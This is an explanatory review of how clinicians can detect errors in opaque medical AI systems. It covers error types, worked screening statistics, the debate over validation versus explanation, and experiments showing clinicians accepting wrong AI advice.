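# Detecting errors in clinical AI recommendations when the reasoning cannot be reconstructed

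## AI errors in medicine and what can be checked without the reasoning

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for disease in medical images, estimate which patients are about to get worse, and draft notes, letters and advice. An AI recommendation is any output of such a system meant to inform a clinical decision, such as a finding, score, diagnosis or suggested treatment. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that their users cannot retrace how the system got from the input to the output. This matters for safety because people usually find mistakes by retracing the reasoning. A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis, for example, asks for the reasons and looks for the step that went wrong. Users of an opaque system cannot inspect its steps, so they must detect errors some other way.

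Checking AI output falls mostly to the clinician. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing output. For example, the software flags a possible lung cancer or drafts a message to a patient, and the clinician, as the "final filter", accepts, rejects or revises the result. AHRQ adds that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking.

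### The systems, and why their reasoning is out of reach

Image-reading software takes a scan or photograph and returns a finding. For example, IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in April 2018, uses photographs of the back of the eye to determine whether a patient with diabetes needs referral for retinal damage. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic system in any medical specialty, meaning that no physician reviews the photograph before the system returns a result. Other image software is assistive. It outlines a layer of tissue or grades a lesion, and a clinician then completes the interpretation.

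Risk scores are numbers calculated from data in the patient's record. The Epic Sepsis Model, used at hundreds of American hospitals, estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text piece by piece. A typical medical use is drafting a clinical note from a consultation.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) takes from Jenna Burrell a distinction between three reasons users cannot follow such systems: the company keeps the product's workings secret, the users lack technical training, or the machine learning itself is too complex. Disclosure and training would address the first two, but the complexity would remain. To build a network that detects retinal damage, for example, developers feed it a large number of photographs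 labelled by experts rather than writing rules for what damage looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. The result is an enormous formula in which no single weight need stand for a haemorrhage or a swollen vessel, so a person could read every weight and still not understand how the network works. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a thought experiment in which the running program is stopped at an arbitrary moment, and no human can account for the state it is in, how it got there or what it will do next. Language models will give a rationale on request, but the rationale is also generated text and need not match whatever produced the answer.

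### Kinds of error

The simplest errors are the missed finding, where the patient has the disease and the system does not flag it, and the false alarm, where the system flags a healthy patient. Where the output is a quantity, it can also simply be the wrong quantity. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Gets it Wrong*, lists wrong doses next to missed drug interactions and false alerts as the ways in which medication software fails. (Alsayed made up the cases, so they illustrate the types and say nothing about how common each one is.)

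These labels describe what is wrong with the output but not where the fault lies, which is often more useful to know for detecting errors. Sometimes the input is wrong, as when somebody uploads another patient's scan or types a weight in pounds into a field for kilograms, and the system processes the bad data correctly. Wrong input can also arise inside the software. Hildt describes a system that researchers tested on calls to the emergency dispatch centre in Copenhagen, in which a Danish speech model transcribes the call and a second model classifies the text as cardiac arrest or not. The system had limitations with callers who had an accent, spoke a dialect or did not speak Danish. If the transcript is garbled, the classifier receives a wrong input, and its output may not show it.

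The same callers also illustrate systematic error in one patient group. Hanhart and Zohar contrast this with the errors of a radiologist, who misses things because of fatigue or personal blind spots, so that the misses are largely unrelated from one patient to the next. A model's misses occur in groups that were scarce in its training data, and they recur at every institution that runs the model. Hanhart and Zohar give the example of a risk algorithm governing the care of millions of people, in which Obermeyer and colleagues demonstrated this pattern.

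A related problem arises when a system that works well on the population it was built for is used on a different one. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for cancer treatment advice, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

An AI-drafted consultation note may include a detail that nobody mentioned or leave out one that matters. Omissions are harder to detect than invented details, which a reader can at least see and question. A reader who was not at the consultation has no particular reason to suspect that something is missing.

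### Counting errors

Judging an output wrong requires a better source of truth to compare it with. This is the reference standard, the best available determination of the truth about a case, such as a biopsy, follow-up or the verdict of an expert panel. It is not always very good. Diagnostic systems learn from labels that are themselves expert judgements, as Hanhart and Zohar note, so the standard that developers test them against also reflects the experts' disagreements. When the software and the standard disagree, the error will sometimes be in the standard rather than the software.

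With a reference standard, a clinician can get most of the information they need from three figures. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the system flags, specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill. In a constructed example, 10,000 people attend screening, 100 of them have the disease, and the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

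| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system misses 10 patients and raises 495 false alarms. Of the 585 people it flags, 90 are ill, which is a positive predictive value of about 15%. This value is low even though both starting figures sounded excellent, because healthy people outnumber ill ones 99 to 1 and a 5% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true cases. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since the system is right about 95% of the time, while a useless system that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time.

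The predictive value also depends on the setting. In a specialist clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, the same software produces 1,800 correct flags and 400 false alarms, a predictive value of about 82%. A hospital can therefore use the figure in the manufacturer's brochure only if its patients resemble those in the manufacturer's tests.

False alarms are easier to catch than misses. The false alarms are among the 585 people the system flagged, and each will probably get a second look anyway. The 10 misses are among the 9,415 people it did not flag, roughly one in 940. Finding them by hand means repeating the whole screening, the work the software was meant to save.

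The Copenhagen system shows a similar trade-off with real data. Hildt reports that in a study on recorded calls, it had significantly higher sensitivity than the human dispatchers, but slightly lower specificity and a lower positive predictive value. It found more of the cardiac arrests but also raised more false alarms, which could send an ambulance where nobody needed one.

Published studies often report another figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Hanhart and Zohar, systems for diabetic eye disease reach pooled values of 0.959 to 0.974 in real-world use, depending on the severity they look for. The Epic Sepsis Model reached 0.63 when Wong and colleagues tested it independently, and it missed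 67% of the patients with sepsis. These results show that a widely used system performed badly overall. Hanhart and Zohar cite it as a second case of error falling on particular groups, but the figures they give cover septic patients as a whole.

### What remains open to checking

The reasoning is only one of the things that could give an error away. Five others stay in view however opaque the system is.

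| What someone can check | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The inputs: right patient, usable image, current values, a patient of the kind the system was built for | Wrong input; use on the wrong patients; invented or omitted text, where the source is at hand for comparison |
| The plausibility of the output, given everything else about the patient | Gross errors, such as an impossible dose or a finding in an organ the patient no longer has; some invented text |
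| Agreement with an independent judgement of the same case | Missed findings and false alarms |
| The later outcome | Missed findings and false alarms, once the disease appears or a test rules it out |
| The track record over many cases | Systematic error in a patient group; poor performance at a new site; drift, a change in conditions over time that alters performance |

Checking the inputs takes little effort and deserves more attention than it gets, but it cannot detect errors that a system makes on good data. Text drafted from a recording or a record is an exception. The input contains the answer, so a reader can find every invention and omission by comparing the draft with its source. However, a full comparison takes about as long as writing the note.

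Checking whether a result is plausible is least effective against dangerous errors that look like ordinary results, though it works best for obvious errors. In the screening example, 99 in 100 people are healthy, so "nothing found" is always plausible, and just as plausible for the 10 patients the system missed.

An independent judgement can catch those errors if the second judge has enough evidence to form one. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study in which Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital whose own readings often differed from the software's. With chest CT, radiologists could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans to work out whether an unexplained mark meant anything. With a single X-ray of a hand, they had almost no further evidence to examine. In two of the three departments, clinicians either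 accepted or dismissed the output without scrutinising it. A primary care doctor with an IDx-DR result and a retinal photograph is in a worse position still, because they cannot check the result against the photograph.

The second judge must also make mistakes on different patients than the system does. Suppose the system misses 10 of the 100 ill people and a doctor reading alone misses 10 as well. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss about one of the same patients. If the same cases are hard for both, they could miss the same 10, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that those patients are well. Hildt reports that in a trial of the Copenhagen system on live calls, the dispatchers and the software missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer.

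Outcomes arrive late and treatment alters them, so they are a less solid check on a recommendation than they seem. Durán and Jongsma discuss a system that predicts sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at the first warning, while others would wait for symptoms. If a baby gets antibiotics and never falls ill, the warning could have been either correct or false. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, raise a harder case, in which a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have become a threat. The patient does well, and nobody has reason to suspect an error. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment.

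### Whether a track record can justify reliance

Unlike the other checks, the track record is evidence about the system and only indirectly about the patient. How much clinicians can rely on it is disputed. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) distinguishes two positions. On the Validation View, a clinician may use an opaque system's output if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician must also be given an explanation of why the system produced that output.

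Defenders of validation often cite drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Trials justify their use, and hardly anyone objects to the lack of a known mechanism. Convincing explanations have also been a poor safeguard in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Clinicians cannot always explain their own diagnoses either, and one researcher quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of interview studies, calls clinicians "black boxes too".

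Durán and Jongsma defend a theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Their example is dose-AI, an imagined opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that a given dose is right because dose-AI yields trustworthy doses most of the time. The evidence for its reliability comes from outside the reasoning: tests against known solutions and experimental data, analyses of whether a result is an artefact of how the developers set up the model, a history of successes and failures in use, and expert judgement. On this account, transparency would help staff little, because a second program that displays dose-AI's workings would also have to be shown to be reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning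 across the sciences.

The formal version states only that the next set of results is more likely to be trustworthy if the system is reliable than if its earlier successes were luck. That is hard to deny, but it does not specify how reliable the system must be, and it concerns sets of results rather than individual ones. If dose-AI gets 97 doses in 100 right, belief in each of the hundred doses is equally justified, including the three that are wrong, so the theory does not help an oncologist who is looking at one of those three. Véliz and colleagues also point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, because they argue that trust does not require transparency but elsewhere call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

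Critics focus on this problem of the exception. Hanhart and Zohar argue that a system is validated across a population while the decision concerns one person, and that a pooled AUROC of 0.96 does not establish whether the system has classified this patient correctly. Their logic is right, but it applies to every blood test as well, so it is not an objection to AI in particular. In the screening example, a flag raises the probability of disease from 1% to 15%, which is information about the person flagged as long as she resembles the people the figures came from. That is hard to determine, because the overall figure cannot settle it and clinicians cannot ask an opaque system, as they could a colleague, whether it took her unusual history into account. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that clinicians find explanations crucial particularly when the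 output contradicts their own judgement, which is when they most need to know whether the patient is an exception.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. That may overstate the difference, since the diagnostic systems Hanhart and Zohar discuss are fixed at the point of clearance. But a fixed system can also go wrong when conditions change. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, an algorithm learns, correctly, that doubtful scans from one postcode tend to mean serious cancer, because there is a toxic factory there. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may then overstate how serious cancer is in patients from that postcode.

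Neither side makes much of the difference in how soon errors become apparent. A doctor who prescribes a drug for blood pressure doesn't know in advance whether the patient will respond, but can measure the pressure a few weeks later and change the dose. A cancer missed on a scan gives no such signal for months or years. The analogy therefore holds best where feedback is quick and the decision is reversible, which are also the cases where a wrong output does least harm.

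Holm adds an argument that has less to do with accuracy. Suppose an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system has an excellent record, but not why it ranks this option first, which she needs to know in order to choose. Véliz and colleagues suspect that such a ranking may contain hidden judgements about pain or length of life that the patient does not share. The output could then be wrong for her without counting as an error against any reference standard. Holm limits the argument to decisions that doctor and patient make together, and allows that validated accuracy may be enough in some other cases.

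In practice the camps are closer than their labels suggest. Durán and Jongsma say that justified belief in a result is not enough to justify acting on it, and that clinicians should not follow even a reliable system without further assessment. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) is more pragmatic, treating opacity as a problem to the extent that it threatens a model's performance beyond the data it came from or the quality of the decisions clinician and machine make together. Hospitals can test both without reconstructing the model's reasoning. In the Copenhagen trial, the software's performance on its own was a poor guide to what it and the dispatchers would achieve together. Hildt reports that the software alone was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers at recognising cardiac arrests, but that dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more of them.

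## How often clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch mistakes made by AI software. Researchers can test this by showing clinicians output known to be wrong and counting how often they reject it. So far, the loss in clinicians' accuracy has ranged from modest to severe, and nearly all the evidence comes from experiments rather than everyday care.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, such as reporting a fracture because the software marked a harmless line on an X-ray. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the clinician misses something the software did not flag, such as a real fracture on an image left unmarked. Clinicians can also reject advice they should accept, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing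 and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion.

### Two fractions that describe reliance

Clinicians' rate of agreement with the AI is a poor measure of automation bias, because they may have reached the same answer on their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) takes a better method from Schemmer and colleagues. Each person records a first judgement, looks at the AI's output and then decides again. The method counts only the cases in which the first judgement and the output differ, because in the others nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

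The method yields two fractions. Uptake of correct advice is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Resistance to wrong advice is how often the person keeps the original answer when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Many papers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Somebody who relied on the AI exactly when they should would score 100% on both.

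In a hypothetical example, a radiologist and a software program each judge whether 100 X-rays show a fracture. The radiologist, working alone, is right on 70, and the software is right on 85.

| First judgement | AI output | Cases | What the radiologist does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches in 20, keeps the wrong answer in 5 | 20 |
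| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the right answer in 3, switches in 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| | | 100 | | 83 |

Her uptake is 20 out of 25, or 80%, and her resistance is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 83%, even though she gave up seven of the ten right answers that the software contradicted.

This is hard to see in the average because uptake affects 25 cases and resistance only 10. The number of cases she gets right is 60 + (25 × uptake) + (10 × resistance). With the same uptake, she would get 80 right with no resistance, still ten more than on her own, and 90 with perfect resistance. The better the software, the fewer cases there are in which resistance can make a difference, so average accuracy becomes an even worse guide to whether anybody is catching the errors.

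Her 83% is also slightly below the 85% that the software reaches alone. If the hospital employs her as a safeguard, the relevant figure is the number of software errors she caught, which was three of 15. In five of the other 12 cases she was wrong from the start, and the software's matching answer can only have reassured her. Clinicians' ability to resist wrong advice is therefore limited by how good they are without help, which is one reason to worry about any loss of skill among people who use AI every day.

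The two fractions need to be read together. A radiologist who ignored the software would have perfect resistance and an accuracy of 70%. Changes to the software can also raise one fraction while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher uptake than feature-based explanations, but lower resistance than no explanation.

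Some researchers measure reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, describes three main approaches and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. The approaches differ, for example, in how they classify a person who is wrong at first, gets wrong advice and still ends up with the right answer. One counts this as appropriate reliance, another counts it as beneficial under-reliance, and the two fractions leave it out. A simpler method, which *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* applies to trainees in breast imaging, counts automation bias whenever the final answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. By that method, the radiologist in the example shows automation bias in 12 cases, including five in which she would have made the same mistake without the software.

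A study of real mammograms produced a result close to the constructed example. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three breast radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists read them first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. With AI, their correct decisions rose from 562 (74%) to 610 (80%), but they found 284 cancers instead of 307. They missed 39 that they had found without AI and found only 16 that they had missed before. The whole improvement came from the healthy women, because they would have recalled 53 of them for further tests instead of 124.

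In the individual readings, the radiologists dropped a suspicion 168 times and added one only six times. In 57 of those 168 readings, the woman had cancer. Some readings would have changed anyway after a gap of several weeks, but chance alone is unlikely to make the changes so one-sided. Whether avoiding unnecessary recalls justified missing these cancers depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall, and an accuracy figure counts the two errors equally.

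### Wrong output on medical images

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment on wrong advice. Sánchez reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

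| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread over half of the mammograms.

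Part of the gap between the columns comes from the help that correct suggestions gave the radiologists. They did not first read the mammograms unaided, so the gap does not directly measure their resistance to wrong suggestions. Still, the inexperienced readers would very likely have rated more than one mammogram in five correctly without any suggestion, so the wrong suggestions must have caused many of their errors.

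Experience protected readers better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, and the AI sometimes marked a harmless variation as one. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune, and the Dratsch results suggest that they are not. Experience may have helped more here because a reader can inspect a marked artery and decide what it is, while a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole image.

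Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found much less damage. They collected their data in 2021 from 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant judged whether anything was wrong in three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn from a pool of 21. The software then showed a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced its result, followed by its verdict and a confidence percentage. Although the software had done well on its developers' test images, it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it got one wrong with a stated confidence of 99.3%.

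When the AI's verdict was right, the participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%. Students' accuracy fell more (from 59.0% to 49.4%) than that of qualified radiographers (from 68.6% to 64.3%). Students also said more often that the verdict had changed their minds (in 32.7% of responses, against 19.3% for radiographers). Rainey and colleagues report statistical significance for the gain from correct verdicts but not for the loss from wrong ones. These changes in accuracy are net figures, in which participants who corrected a wrong answer offset those who abandoned a right one, so more people may have followed the bad advice than the small fall suggests.

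Participants had done better on their own in the cases where the software was wrong than in those where it was right. They therefore had many correct answers that the wrong advice could have changed, and they kept most of them.

It is unclear why the radiographers did so and the mammogram readers did not. The radiographers committed to an answer before seeing the software's verdict, and they soon began to doubt the software. Their average trust fell from about 4 out of 5 to just over 3 by the end, although nobody told them which verdicts were wrong. The mammogram readers had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. But the tasks also differed, and many of the radiographers took part on mobile phones, which are unsuitable for looking for fractures.

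These experiments mostly concern errors of commission. For errors of omission, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included far more AI errors than ordinary screening would. The result is still serious, because the readers could find these cancers without AI. It also undermines the common argument that a finding missed by the software does no harm because the radiologist looks at the image anyway.

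### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A radiologist can check an AI's mark on an image by looking at the marked spot. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, and Sánchez suggests this may be why doctors cannot easily tell when to accept an AI's diagnosis.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 to test how doctors respond to wrong AI advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors, which Sánchez describes as clinically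 significant, in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which suggestions each participant had received scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with planted errors.

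These averages probably understate the effect of wrong suggestions. They appear to cover all six cases, but both groups received good advice on three of them. If the planted errors had no effect on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors could not have misled the rest, so the loss was presumably larger still among those who did consult it.

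However, the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 80%, some of the gap would be due to the help one group received rather than harm to the other. The physicians also did not record an initial diagnosis, so nobody can calculate how many abandoned a correct one.

The trial cannot show that training does not work, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. All the participants had taken the course, as Sánchez points out, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained doctors might have done worse. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a remedy other than training.

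Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu attribute Qazi's result to the ordinary effect of misinformation and object to calling it automation bias. People tend to do worse when a usually good source gives them a wrong answer, whether that source is a chatbot or a consultant.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues doesn't show whether the physicians deferred to a machine in particular or would have deferred to any advice. Testing this would have required another group that received the same wrong suggestions under a colleague's name. Sánchez describes an experiment that did make this comparison. Physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. That supports the view that physicians would defer to advice from either source. The trial's result is more worrying because the physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT's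 advice and had practised doubting it, but neither fact separates trust in machines from trust in advice generally.

The right remedy depends on why doctors accept wrong AI advice. If they trust AI too much, teaching them about its failures should help. If they are poor at testing advice from any source, they need practice in checking it against the case in front of them. The comparison with human advisers is limited, because a doctor can question a colleague's reasoning but cannot rely on a language model's account of its own.

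Doctors also fail to follow good suggestions from language models. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians can't have used many of its better answers. Goh and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. Together with Qazi's result, the trial suggests that the main problem is telling good advice from bad. Asking doctors to trust the software less would not solve this, because they would then reject more good advice too.

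### Learning from what happens to patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors who cannot judge an individual recommendation still notice, after treating enough patients, that a system keeps getting things wrong. They ran two online experiments, with 105 physicians in one and 118 in the other.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The physicians did not know that the labels were meaningless and that patients in both groups had the same chance of recovery. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

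| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

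In both experiments the physicians followed the labels and continued to believe them. They also wrongly concluded that the useless drug worked. Neither their general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was made a detectable difference in the experiment that measured them.

The physicians' own treatment choices produced misleading evidence. With the effective drug, an average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the "highly sensitive" group would recover, compared with 14 in the other group. The labels would seem right to a physician who kept a rough count of recoveries, even though the difference came entirely from who got the drug. To find the error, she would have to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

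With the useless drug, about 21 patients would recover in each group, so physicians could have found that the labels were wrong by counting recoveries. But people tend to remember cases in which a patient was treated and then recovered. The average physician would have seen about 16 such cases among the "highly sensitive" patients and eight among the others. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave the useless drug more often also rated it more highly. This correlation is consistent with selective memory misleading them, but does not prove it.

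Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments were artificial. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, and they had no information about whether anyone had validated the system, though they may reasonably have assumed that someone had. A doctor is often right to trust a tested classification over a few dozen outcomes of her own, so not every physician who kept to the labels was careless. The rating of 67.6 for a drug that made no difference is harder to excuse.

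The AI may again have contributed little to this pattern. An earlier study by the same group found it in members of the public, even though the study did not present the labels as the work of an AI. This further supports the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that people are vulnerable to wrong information in general.

People can learn to rely on a system more appropriately when its errors are less skewed. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 members of the public use an AI tool to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants' reliance became more appropriate over time with a version trained on balanced data, but a version trained on too many dengue cases disrupted this.

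### Why catch rates in practice may differ

These experiments show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but a hospital can't apply the catch rates to its own staff. It isn't clear whether clinicians catch wrong advice more or less often in practice than in the experiments.

The most obvious difference is how often the AI was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions on 30% of the test mammograms, the radiographers' software was wrong on 43% of examinations, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases. Software in clinical use should be wrong less often. Fewer errors would give clinicians fewer chances to be misled, so the total harm should be smaller. If the AI had wrongly contradicted the radiologist in the constructed example on one X-ray per 100 instead of ten, she would, at 30% resistance, have abandoned 0.7 right answers instead of seven.

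But clinicians could well catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in experiments. A clinician who has checked 200 outputs and found nothing wrong has good reason to think that checking is a waste of time, and she may look less carefully at the next one. In the mammogram experiment, participants saw only ten correct suggestions before the errors began, while clinicians in practice may see hundreds. Participants who meet an error every few cases may also become suspicious, as the radiographers seem to have done.

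None of these experiments presented the same wrong advice at different error rates, so they cannot show how large this effect is. The nearest evidence concerns how common the disease is. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared the radiologists in their experiment with those who had first read the same mammograms in routine screening, where very few women have cancer. The original readers had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, where half the women had cancer, the radiologists working without AI found 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. Nobody had told them the proportion, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed it and became more willing to flag possible cancer.

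The original readers also had information about symptoms and earlier biopsies, which may explain part of that difference. Still, if clinicians look less hard for cancer when it is rare, they may also look less hard for AI errors when those are rare. This is an analogy and needs to be tested directly.

Not having a real patient probably makes errors harder to catch in experiments. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis on the ward can examine the patient again, order another test or ask the family what happened, while a participant with a written case has only the text. Mistakes in an experiment also harm nobody, so participants may take less care than with a real patient.

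Time pressure makes clinicians less likely to catch errors. The physicians in Qazi's study had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, with no other patients waiting. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, all of which are common in hospitals. AI may also reduce the time clinicians spend looking. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, two radiologists' average reading time per examination fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI. Hospitals often buy software to save this time, some of which clinicians might have used to notice an error.

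Measurements from real care would settle much of this, but they are scarce. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. About 86% reported positive results, but many took place in controlled settings, and relatively few examined patient outcomes or whether clinicians' reliance matched the quality of the advice. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 did so mainly by asking people about it. Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for measuring how often clinicians catch wrong advice, because physicians' opinions of the AI in the invented-drug experiment did not predict how closely they followed it.

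Large trials in routine care usually don't measure how often clinicians catch wrong AI advice. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, according to Sánchez. This is strong evidence that the radiologists and the software did well together, but it doesn't show how often the radiologists met a wrong output or what they did about it. As in the constructed example, the overall result could be good even if resistance was poor.

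When Wong and colleagues independently tested the Epic Sepsis Model, about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians may well have caught many of these errors by dismissing the alerts one by one. But Sánchez reports that hospitals were using the model before any independent evaluation, and that nobody had recognised how poorly it performed. Clinicians also had no alert to question when the model missed an episode of sepsis.

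A hospital that wanted to measure how often its clinicians catch wrong AI advice would need the clinician's first judgement, the AI's output, the final decision and a reference standard for each case. Most of this never enters the record. Overrides are easier to count, but the count alone doesn't distinguish caught errors from correct advice that clinicians rejected.

Even with complete records, a hospital using accurate software has few errors to learn from. Suppose a system is wrong on 20 of 1,000 scans and the clinicians' first judgement was right on 12 of those, leaving 12 cases from which to estimate resistance. If the clinicians kept the right answer in six of them, the 95% confidence interval for their resistance would run from about 21% to 79%.

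## Explanations and citations as a means of checking

Developers can try to help clinicians tell good advice from bad by showing them more than the recommendation. Image software may lay a heat map over the scan, a risk score may come with a list of the variables that raised it, and a language model can write out reasons or cite sources. This material substitutes for the system's reasoning, which stays as opaque as before.

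An explanation could expose an error by showing the clinician that something irrelevant determined the output. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually determined the output. But even an unfaithful explanation can point to evidence that the clinician can examine herself, such as a shadow on an X-ray or a paragraph in a guideline.

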